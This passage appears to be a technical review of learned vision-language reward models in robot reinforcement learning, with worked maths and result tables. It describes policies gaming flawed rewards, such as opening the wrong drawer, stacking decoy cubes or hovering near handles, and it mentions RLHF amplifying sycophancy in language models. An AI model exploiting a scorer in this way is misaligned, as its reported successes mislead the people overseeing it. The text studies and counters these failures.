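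Training π0.5 on WEAVER's predictions improved its success rate on the real robot by 38%. Jain and colleagues describe this as requiring no real-world interaction, although the world model had already learned from the real attempts. Training on filtered real data did only 4% better on average, and combining the two kinds of data worked best.

### Distance from a predicted state to a goal

Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *NORA-1.5*, do without a judge. They measure how close the predicted result of an action is to an image of the goal. Their world model, V-JEPA2-AC, takes the current image o and a sequence of actions a, and predicts the embedding W(o, a) of the image that would follow. If J(g) is the embedding of the goal image and a* is the action in a demonstration, the reward is

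R = −‖J(g) − W(o, a)‖₁ − 0.5 ‖a* − a‖₁

The first term rewards actions whose predicted result resembles the goal. The second keeps the actions close to the demonstration, to compensate for noise in the predictions. Using the demonstration alone would penalise other good ways of doing the task. The goal image can show either the end of the task or a *subgoal*, the scene a few steps later in the demonstration.

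The policy proposes several action sequences, and the reward ranks them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then trains the policy to favour the higher-ranked sequence in each pair. Hung and colleagues tested different versions of the reward on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, and on 13 real tasks with ten trials each:

| Reward | SimplerEnv | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.9% | 56.9% |
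| Final goal only | 76.4% | – |
| Subgoal only | 78.7% | – |
| Demonstrated action only | 81.2% | 57.7% |
| Final goal and demonstrated action | 82.8% | 61.5% |
| Subgoal and demonstrated action | 79.0% | 70.0% |

Rewarding only closeness to the final goal made the policy worse. It did the most harm on a task that required moving one object near another without hitting obstacles, probably because an image of the goal doesn't show which routes are safe. In simulation, most of the gain came from rewarding closeness to the demonstrations. On the real robot, that reward alone had almost no effect, and adding subgoals helped most. The best version in simulation was not the best on the robot, which is a reason to test such rewards on the robot itself.

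### Choosing actions without training

A system can also use predicted futures to choose actions while the robot works, without changing the policy. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) does this with the policy π₀, a world model and VLAC, none of them trained on data from the test environment. At each decision, DreamSteer takes five action sequences from the policy and adds eight simple movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper. The world model predicts a short video for each of the 13 options. VLAC scores the progress between successive frames, and the robot carries out the option with the highest total.

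On pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects, DreamSteer raised the success rate from 23.75% to 66.25% over 80 real trials. Choosing among only the policy's own five suggestions gave 42.5%, so adding the simple movements helped. Choosing at random from all 13 options never succeeded, and neither did using only the simple movements. In scenes with several objects, the robot went for the correct one in 56.25% of trials with DreamSteer and 38.75% without it.

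Cui and colleagues also compared VLAC's scores for real clips with its scores for predicted versions of the same clips, and found a correlation of 0.66. This tests whether the predictions preserve what VLAC's scores depend on, but not whether those scores measure progress accurately.

The policy never trains on these scores, so it can't learn to exploit their errors. A wrong score can still make the robot choose a bad action, and choosing the highest of 13 scores favours options that VLAC scores too highly. Cui and colleagues saw this happen when different outcomes looked alike from the one available camera. The method is also slow, taking about 13 seconds per choice, although evaluating the options in parallel would reduce the delay.

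## What happens when a policy is optimised against the score

Unlike DreamSteer, reinforcement learning changes the policy in response to the scores, so it can reinforce behaviour that the reward model overrates. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), for example, an agent learning to assemble a nut earned increasing reward from a VLM but never completed the task.

Measuring the success rate reveals a failure like that, but a reward model's errors are harder to spot when the policy is also getting better at the task.

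### Why false positives usually do more harm

Researchers knew before VLMs supplied rewards that false positives and false negatives have unequal effects. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, trained a robot arm to move its gripper to a target position. The correct reward was positive close to the target and negative everywhere else. They randomly flipped some negative rewards to positive (false positives) in one version and some positive rewards to negative (false negatives) in another. The arm still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as false positives increased.

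The successes that still earned a reward were enough to guide the arm to the target. False positives also usually have far more opportunities to occur. Suppose the gripper spends 40 steps of a 50-step episode away from the target and 10 at it. A false-negative rate of 20% removes two of the ten correct rewards, while a false-positive rate of 20% adds eight incorrect ones.

The flips in this experiment were random, so no wrong position reliably earned a reward. A VLM tends to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a policy can learn to repeat behaviour that the VLM wrongly rewards.

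Lin and colleagues responded with a reward that is positive only when the camera image exactly matches the goal image, so it has no false positives. Since an exact match almost never happens, they also relabelled past attempts, treating an image the robot reached as if it had been the goal. On a simulated rope-pushing task, only this method and a reward based on the true state worked reasonably well. With rewards based on learned image embeddings, the agent found states that scored well but did not achieve the goal.

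### Misleading rewards in three games

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same problem with CLIP-based rewards. Its agents played Montezuma's Revenge (a platform game), Minigrid (simple rooms) and Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game), with written instructions for each stage. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on expert play and used its similarity scores as an extra reward.

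The first test of the scores used examples altered so that the recording no longer matched the instruction. Some recordings ran backwards, some instructions began with "do not", and other examples had two subtasks in swapped order or the second one cut off. These examples still scored highly, even though the fine-tuning data had included similar ones labelled as mismatches.

These errors affected training. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, agents trained with the two VLM rewards scored 12.4 and 19.4 on a measure that combines success rates across subtasks, compared with 24.9 for agents without a VLM reward. Agents with an *exploration bonus*, a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, scored 55.5. In Crafter, agents with the VLM rewards also did worse than agents without one, although 98% of the positive judgements on held-out recordings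 were correct. They did worse partly because the fixed instructions didn't tell the agent what to do when a zombie attacked.

To separate the effect of false positives from CLIP's other weaknesses, Huang and colleagues wrote simulated reward models that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in this table also had an exploration bonus:

| Additional reward | Agents that got through the three rooms |
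|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Correct reward for each instruction, in order | 100% |
| Small rewards for merely coming near each target | 73.3% |
| Rewards for completing instructions in any order | 16.7% |

In the last case, the agent kept returning to the door to get the reward for the final instruction, even though it didn't have the key. Completing every instruction would have earned more, but the agent didn't learn to do so in the training time available.

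The first row can be read as a reward model that misses every success. The agent does so well there only because the exploration bonus kept it trying new things. Without the bonus, agents with no additional reward never succeeded, while agents with the correct reward always did. Missed successes therefore do little harm only when the agent has another way to reach the goal.

Huang and colleagues proposed a more cautious reward called BiMI, short for "binary mutual information". For an instruction l and a recent stretch of play τ, it is

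r = max(1[s(τ, l) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

where s is the VLM's similarity score. The bracket equals 1 if the score reaches a threshold q, which is chosen using correct examples, and 0 otherwise. The agent can earn the reward only once per instruction. The term p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score reached the threshold. If the VLM seems to detect "climb the ladder" at 30% of all steps, the reward for climbing it falls from 1 to 0.7.

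BiMI raised the two Minigrid scores from 12.4 to 37.5 and from 19.4 to 33.6. In Montezuma's Revenge, it helped most when combined with an exploration bonus, scoring 0.267 compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone. But it lowered both scores in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive. BiMI reduces the reward for frequent detections even when they are correct.

These results are older and come from games whose graphics do not look much like CLIP's training images. Newer models trained on robot video make fewer such mistakes, but Luo and colleagues found that optimisation can still amplify the remaining ones.

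### Opening both drawers more often

In their drawer task, the upper drawer starts partly open and the robot has to open the middle one. An episode counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer does not open to 54 mm and the upper one opens more than 20 mm further. The initial policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test episodes and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%.

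Luo and colleagues trained this policy against several rewards and repeated the test. The table gives the changes in percentage points, averaged over five training runs for Robometer and the simulator's reward and three for the others:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
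| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All the learned rewards made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. The simulator's reward raised success without a clear change in wrong-object failures, so the learned rewards, rather than the task or the training algorithm, caused the increase. Across eight runs with each reward, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's reward.

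Liang and colleagues, who trained Robometer partly on comparisons with failed attempts, found that RoboReward overrated wrong-object failures. Robometer has the same weakness. Their recipe for using it gives a progress reward and ends the episode once the success probability passes 0.6. In a related drawer experiment, the success probability reached this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

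The extra wrong-object failures mostly replaced other failures, not successes. The robot had learned to pull drawers open more reliably without learning which one to pull. Luo and colleagues compared a second initial policy before and after Robometer training, using the same starting conditions. Across five runs, 302 episodes went from some other failure to success, and 189 went from some other failure to the wrong drawer. Another 45 went from success to the wrong drawer, and 50 went from the wrong drawer to success.

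The same thing happened on a physical Franka arm, using policies trained in simulation. Each row combines 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the effect on the robot is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. Someone who measured only success would have concluded that Robometer training worked.

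### Why both outcomes grow

A common way to describe this kind of training is that the policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces episode τ, and π(τ) the probability under the new policy. The objective is to maximise

J = Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the initial one. A smaller β penalises this movement less, which makes the optimisation stronger.

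The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a constraint with a multiplier μ and set the derivative for each episode to zero:

r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β − μ = 0

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under this objective therefore keeps the initial policy's episodes but gives each one a new weight, exp(r/β).

Suppose that a policy starts with 20% successes, 15% wrong-object failures and 65% other failures, and that all episodes of the same kind get the same score. With β = 0.3, the calculation is as follows:

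| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Weight, exp(r/0.3) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.80 | 14.39 | 2.88 | 48% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 0.75 | 12.18 | 1.83 | 31% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.20 | 1.95 | 1.27 | 21% |

Each new share is the corresponding product divided by the total of all three. Wrong-object failures double, even though they always score lower than successes, because they score much higher than most of the episodes they replace.

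The general rule comes from taking the logarithm of an outcome's share and differentiating it with respect to 1/β, the strength of optimisation. When scores are constant within each outcome, the derivative is

(the outcome's score) − (the average score of all episodes)

An outcome's share grows as long as it scores above the current average. The average starts at about 0.40, so the share of wrong-object failures, which score 0.75, grows at first. It peaks at about 34%, when β is 0.17 and the average has risen to 0.75, and then declines slowly. At β = 0.05, success has reached 78% and wrong-object failures are still at 22%, above their starting share.

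If the two top scores were reversed, with 0.75 for success and 0.80 for the wrong object, the success rate would also rise at first, reaching 44% at β = 0.1. It would then fall to 33% at β = 0.05 as wrong-object failures replaced successes. This is the more familiar kind of over-optimisation, where pushing the score higher eventually makes the policy worse.

Luo and colleagues also saw this in experiments where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen diffusion model. In one experiment, training on Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 and raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54. Training on true completion instead produced 54 successes and one wrong-object failure. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 settings they tested this way.

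Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same reweighting to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more likely to agree with a user's false belief. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential weight among the initial model's outputs. When scores vary within an outcome, a few very high ones can dominate that weight, so average scores are a reliable guide only under weak optimisation. The size of the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's initial frequency, so reweighting can't amplify a mistake that the initial policy never makes.

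Unlike the formula, real training can create new behaviour. To test the formula against training, Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial policy's 512 drawer episodes, choosing β so that the average Robometer score rose by as much as it had in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula was much less accurate for some other rewards. For a success classifier, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 16. It is therefore better at predicting which outcomes will become more common than how large the increases will be.

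### How an accuracy figure hides the problem

On the initial policy's drawer episodes, Robometer has a ROC-AUC of 0.850 for telling successes from failures. When the only failures included are those involving the wrong drawer, its ROC-AUC drops to 0.539, barely better than guessing.

ROC-AUC is the share of success–failure pairs that the model puts in the right order, so we can split it by the kind of failure in each pair. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not. The wrong-drawer failures therefore make up 72/424, or 17%, of the pairs:

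0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

The 0.914 figure is for other failures, most of which are easy to recognise because no drawer has moved far. These failures contribute so much to the total that the overall figure would still be about 0.76 even if Robometer ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success.

With the second initial policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer did tend to rank episodes that opened the wrong drawer above successful ones. The ROC-AUC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, and 13 of the 16 highest-scoring episodes opened the wrong drawer. The overall ROC-AUC was still 0.813.

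Reporting the two figures separately would help, but even a perfect ranking doesn't make a reward safe to optimise. In the worked example, every success scores above every failure, so the ROC-AUC is 1.0, yet wrong-object failures still double. This can happen because the effect of training also depends on the gaps between scores, and ROC-AUC measures only their order.

This may still be consistent with the finding by Lee and colleagues that more accurate reward models train better policies, with a correlation of 0.83, because a more accurate reward can increase both task success and wrong-object failures. Lee and colleagues measured only task success, which also rose when Luo and colleagues trained with Robometer.

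In the worked example, suppose an earlier version of the reward model gave other failures a score of 0.4 instead of 0.2. With β at 0.3, training would produce 40% successes and 25% wrong-object failures. Lowering the score to 0.2 makes the reward more accurate, since a failure should score low. It raises success to 48%, as Lee and colleagues' result would suggest, but it also raises wrong-object failures to 31%, because both outcomes now score further above the other failures.

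Lee and colleagues also compared only versions of a single model, whose errors of every kind probably shrank during fine-tuning. Average accuracy is useful for ruling out weak reward models, but predicting what a policy will learn from a strong one requires checking which failures that model scores too highly.

### Which words affect the score

The drawer scores might be wrong because Robometer can't tell the drawers apart in the images, or because it ignores the word "middle". Luo and colleagues tested the second possibility by rescoring 3,584 recorded episodes with different instructions. These are the average scores:

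| Instruction | Episodes that opened the middle drawer | Episodes that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer does use the instruction, since its scores drop sharply when the instruction mentions a cup. But naming the top drawer raises the scores of episodes in which the robot opened the middle one, and slightly lowers the scores of those in which it opened the top one. The score depends on the kind of task and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

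Other VLMs have the opposite problem and change their scores when only the phrasing changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested this with 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. The paraphrases changed individual words, rearranged sentences, or switched between describing the action and describing the goal. Rewording could change the verdict on the same recording from failure to success. Both open and proprietary models had this problem, and it got worse as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

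Dedicated reward models trained on scored robot recordings were much more stable. This helps when people phrase the same request in different ways, but stability can also come from ignoring part of the instruction. A model that ignores "middle" will give consistent scores for every paraphrase that changes only that word. A useful test therefore needs some rewordings that keep the meaning, where the score should stay the same, and some that name a different object, where it should change.

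### Predicting the problem before training

The reweighting formula needs only episodes from the initial policy, so it can be tested as a prediction. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second task, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block. The decoy was a second cube, either blue or a similar red.

The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour. Stacking the decoy therefore competed directly with stacking the target, because a policy that learned to prefer one position would pick up whichever cube was there. Robometer also favoured a position. With the near-red decoy, it scored stacks made from the second position higher than stacks made from the first, regardless of which cube the robot used. Before training, the researchers predicted what would happen in three arrangements:

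| First position | Second position | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Near-red decoy | Target | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target | Near-red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the first arrangement, Robometer's average score was 0.67 for stacking the decoy and 0.55 for stacking the target. Swapping the cubes put the target in the position Robometer favoured, so the same position bias helped the robot do the task. In the third arrangement, Robometer scored the red target much higher than the blue decoy. Because the policy chose the same position for both decoys, that difference outweighed the position bias. Success rose to 88% and 84% in the last two arrangements.

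The first two rows used the same robot, reward model and training method, and differed only in the positions of the cubes. Good results in one arrangement can therefore be due to luck.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check to run before training:

1. Run the initial policy, for 120 to 512 episodes in their experiments.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
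3. Score every episode with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the episodes they could replace. If it is higher, training will probably make them more common.

The check takes far fewer labels than judging all 5,040 episodes of a training run. It was correct in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. It also worked on videos from the Franka arm, where the initial policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its episodes.

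The fourth step takes some judgement about which episodes to use for comparison. On the drawer task, the right comparison was with all episodes, because a wrong-object failure could replace any of them, but on the stacking task it was with successful stacks. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all episodes averaged 0.34, so comparing with all episodes would have given a false warning. The person running the check also has to know which mistake to look for, and the check can't reveal mistakes that appear only during training. All nine studies came from one research group and used two tasks.

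### Putting the other objects back

Optimising more gently doesn't solve the problem. In the runs that started from the second initial policy, success and wrong-object failures both rose from one checkpoint to the next, so stopping early would also have given up part of the improvement. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" made the ranking worse, as expected from the instruction test.

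Luo and colleagues instead changed the images given to the reward model. After each simulated episode, they restored the simulator to each of the eight moments shown in the reward frames. They moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, left the robot and the named object where they were, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer back where it started and the middle drawer still shut.

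This reduced the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all episodes, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. After training, success on the drawer task had risen by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures had risen by 1.9 points, both almost the same as with the simulator's true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the robot no longer stacked the decoy. On the Franka arm, the new policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials and the original Robometer policies in 24.2%, while their success rates were about the same.

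Two control experiments help explain why this worked. Rendering the images again without moving anything back didn't fix the problem, so the improvement didn't come from a change in image quality. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut drawer successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In nearly all of its successes, the initial policy had nudged another drawer slightly, so the rule removed the reward for those attempts too.

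The method needs no success labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore past states and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It can't be applied directly to video from a physical robot, and the policies tested on the Franka arm were trained in simulation. It also hides any damage to other objects. If the robot opened the middle drawer and knocked over a vase on the way, the new images would show the vase standing. A task that depends on leaving the surroundings alone would need a separate penalty.

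Where labels are available, a small classifier can supply the reward. Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 drawer episodes labelled by the simulator, using the policy's own image features. For the second initial policy, training on the classifier's success probability raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, while training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Multiplying the two scores worked no better than using the classifier alone.

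## Keeping verified success in charge of training

Luo and colleagues used labelled episodes to build a better reward, then trained on that reward alone. Another approach is to reward verified success throughout training and use the VLM's score only as guidance. The score helps the agent find its first successes. Errors in the score should not change which behaviour earns the most reward, but whether they do depends on how the score is included in the reward.

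### Guidance that cancels out

Suppose a robot earns 1 for opening a drawer, which ends the episode, and an extra reward for any outward movement, up to 1 for the full distance. Opening the drawer in one go earns 2. Pulling it halfway out earns 0.5 and pushing it back carries no penalty, so a robot that alternates between these two movements for 75 decisions earns 19 without ever fully opening the drawer.

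This has happened in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

*Potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, makes such loops worthless. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how good each state is. Every move from state s to state s′ then earns the verified reward plus

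F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be the drawer's opening on a scale from 0 to 1, and let γ be 0.99. Pulling the drawer halfway out earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.495. Pushing it back earns 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is discounted to −0.495 because it comes one decision later, so the loop earns zero in total. Without the γ in front of Φ(s′), each loop would earn 0.005.

The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of T steps:

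F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_{T−1}
= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})]
= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. From any later state s, the shift is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so the ranking of its actions stays the same too. As Klassen points out, shaping also keeps nearly optimal policies nearly optimal. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best is still 0.1 below it after shaping.

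Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward can guarantee this in every environment. The guarantee doesn't cover how fast the agent learns, and a bad potential can send it in the wrong direction for a long time. The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, because the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. A VLM's estimate of progress is a rough substitute, and Tan and colleagues used Robo-Dopamine's estimates as the potential.

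### Why the potential must end at zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that an agent can learn to choose the wrong goal if potentials count at the end of an episode. In its example, one goal has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent receives 1,000 for reaching the first goal and 110 for reaching the second, so it learns to choose the first. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the correct order, because the agent then receives only the true rewards of 0 and 100.

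The same rule matters when a VLM overrates a wrong-object failure. In this invented example, the task is to open the middle drawer, Φ is the VLM's score, its starting value is 0.10, and there is no discounting:

| How the episode ends | Verified reward | VLM's final score | Return if Φ ends at zero | Return if Φ keeps the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The middle drawer is open | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
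| The upper drawer is open | 0 | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| No drawer has moved | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

If Φ is set to zero at the end of the episode, opening the upper drawer brings no more total reward than doing nothing, because the robot receives 0.65 as the drawer opens but loses it by the end. If Φ keeps the final score, a robot that can't yet open the middle drawer has an incentive to open the upper one.

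### VLM-PBRS: a potential from comparisons

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, built a potential from the kind of comparisons that RL-VLM-F uses. If x is the score that the learned reward network gives an image, the potential in their method, VLM-PBRS, is

Φ = 0.9 × 1/(1 + e^(−x))

or zero in a terminal state. The formula keeps Φ below 0.9. Reaching a goal that ends the episode earns a verified reward of 1 and costs at most 0.9 in lost potential, so the final step always earns a positive reward.

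They trained policies from scratch on four Meta-World tasks and three in Franka Kitchen, with five runs per method. Episodes had a fixed length, and the simulator gave a reward of 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position. The VLMs were small, with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and 8 billion for Franka Kitchen. Each labelled 20 pairs every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 pairs over a run of a million steps.

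To test whether the potential form mattered, Müller and Kudenko also trained policies with RL-VLM-F's learned reward added directly to the simulator's sparse reward. The table compares both methods with the sparse reward alone. It also shows how often the VLM chose correctly in a separate test on images from expert episodes, where always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%.

| Task | Correct choices | Score used as a potential | Score added directly |
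|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Better | Better |
| Turn a burner knob | 70.2% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Better | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Better | Better |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better | Worse |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better | Worse |

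With the sparse reward alone, some runs reached the goal by chance and quickly learned the task, while many never reached it and learned nothing. VLM-PBRS made the first success more likely. On the button task, runs with VLM-PBRS even learned faster than runs with the benchmark's hand-written dense reward.

The labels helped even though they were only slightly better than guessing. Much of the error in Meta-World came from the VLM's bias toward the second image, which it chose at least 80% of the time. Training pairs are in random order, so this bias favours each image about equally often. It makes the learned scores less distinct but doesn't consistently favour bad states.

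Müller and Kudenko then replaced the VLM with labels from the simulator and reversed some of them. On the door task, with 20 runs per setting, policies still learned to open the door when every label was wrong, although they tended to start more slowly than with the sparse reward alone. Labels began to speed up learning at about 60% accuracy. The method tolerates wrong labels much better than RoboStep, which never takes back the bonus for an accepted step.

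### When there is no verified reward

Potential-based shaping can't replace a verified reward. Without the verified reward in the drawer example, the first row's return falls from 0.90 to −0.10, the same as the other two. Every policy then earns the same return, so training doesn't favour opening the middle drawer.

If Φ kept its final value, the agent would be trained to maximise the VLM's final score. It would earn 0.65 for the upper drawer and 0.70 for the middle one, which is close to the situation in *CriticHack*. A potential made from a VLM's score can still prevent loops in this case, but it can't correct errors in how the VLM scores success.

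### FuRL: correcting similarity with successful episodes

Many methods simply add the VLM's score to the verified reward, which gives no such guarantee. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, studied how this fails when the score is the similarity between an image and the instruction. The reward at each step is

r = r_task + 0.05 × r_VLM

where r_task is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. An agent told to open a door moved its gripper to roughly where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never succeeded. Another agent, told to close a window, hovered near the window without touching its handle either. An agent in this position collects a fairly high similarity at every step, and any move towards the handle may lower it. The reward of 1 would easily outweigh the loss, but it can't influence an agent that has never received it.

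FuRL tackles the problem in two ways. The first is to adjust the similarity score. The VLM's own weights stay fixed, while two small networks learn to transform its image and text embeddings. Once the agent has succeeded, these networks train on pairs of images with the loss

max(0, r_VLM(worse image) − r_VLM(better image) + δ)

where δ is the margin by which the better image should win. If the worse image scores 0.30, the better one 0.25, and δ is 0.10, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero when the better image leads by 0.10.

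FuRL trains its networks on pairs of images in which one is treated as better. In some pairs, the better image comes from a successful episode and the other from a failed one. These pairs can be misleading, because successful and failed episodes may begin with nearly identical images. Other pairs take both images from the same successful episode and treat the later one as better, which helps the networks learn which parts of a success come later. Before the first success, FuRL has only failures to compare, so it ranks images by how close their embeddings are to that of a goal image.

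FuRL's other remedy is to have two policies take turns within each episode. One trains on the combined reward and the other only on r_task. They switch after a randomly chosen number of steps and keep alternating until the episode ends. If the first policy is stuck beside the door, the second can move the arm away, because its reward doesn't include similarity. Both learn from a shared memory of past steps. The policies stop alternating after the agent has collected 2,500 steps from successful episodes, and the final test uses the policy trained on the combined reward.

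Fu and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks with fixed goal positions. The VLM was LIV, and each result averages five runs of a million steps:

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Verified reward only | 37% |
| Verified reward plus LIV similarity | 28% |
| The same, with policies taking turns | 54% |
| FuRL without a goal image | 70% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the unadjusted similarity score made the agent perform worse than it did with no guidance. Taking turns accounted for the first 26 points of improvement, and adjusting the score accounted for most of the rest. Without taking turns, FuRL failed completely on some tasks, including pressing a button from above, because it never found a success to learn from. The gain was smaller when goal positions varied between episodes, from 49.8% with the verified reward alone to 64.6% with FuRL.

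None of the methods ever succeeded at inserting a peg or at picking up an object and placing it. These tasks require a grasp followed by a precise movement, and an agent that never completes both steps has no successful episode to correct the score with.

### Demo2Reward: labelled demonstrations before training

Checking success at every step may be impossible on a physical robot. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* introduces Demo2Reward, which uses verified outcomes only before training, to improve the judge's prompt.

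In the paper's nut-assembly experiment, the reward rose without a single success, which shows why the prompt needed improvement. Qwen3-VL-8B judged at every step whether the nut was on its peg, and its answers were the only reward. On clips from three demonstrations, it had accepted 5.3% of the unfinished attempts but only 0.6% of the finished ones, so an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn a reward.

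Demo2Reward starts with a few demonstrations in which a person has labelled every frame as finished or unfinished. It cuts each one into clips that run from the first frame to every later frame, so a single demonstration supplies many labelled examples. It then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. A second VLM receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong.
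2. It writes a new instruction.
3. The judge labels all the clips again using that instruction.
4. The new instruction replaces the old one if it gets a higher score.

The score is the share of unfinished clips the judge rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips it accepts. This puts nearly all the weight on avoiding false positives. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search finds such an instruction, it rarely moves away from it. Demo2Reward therefore runs the whole search ten times and keeps the best result.

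| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg (Meta-World) | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg (RoboMimic) | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

These figures come from the same clips that guided the search, so the judge would probably make more mistakes on new attempts. The original instruction for the can described the scene and the goal. The new one also requires the can to sit stably in a compartment, with the gripper motionless and no longer holding it. This rules out the judge's usual mistake of reporting success while the robot was still carrying the object.

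Other instructions rely on details of the simulator that aren't part of the task. The instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a green dot near the spout, probably the marker that Meta-World draws at the goal. Müller and Kudenko removed such markers from their images. An alternative instruction for closing a box requires the closed box to hang above the table. Policies trained with it did about as well as those trained with the others, but a change of scene or camera could easily make the instruction useless.

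To test the prompts in training, the researchers gave one reward at the end of each episode. On four Meta-World tasks, the new prompts raised success by up to 40% over the original ones. Even policies trained with the true reward peaked at only about 60–80% success. Those trained with RoboReward or RoboCLIP almost never succeeded. On the two tasks tested, showing the judge a demonstration alongside each attempt worked less well than using the original prompt alone, so the same recordings were more useful for rewriting the prompt.

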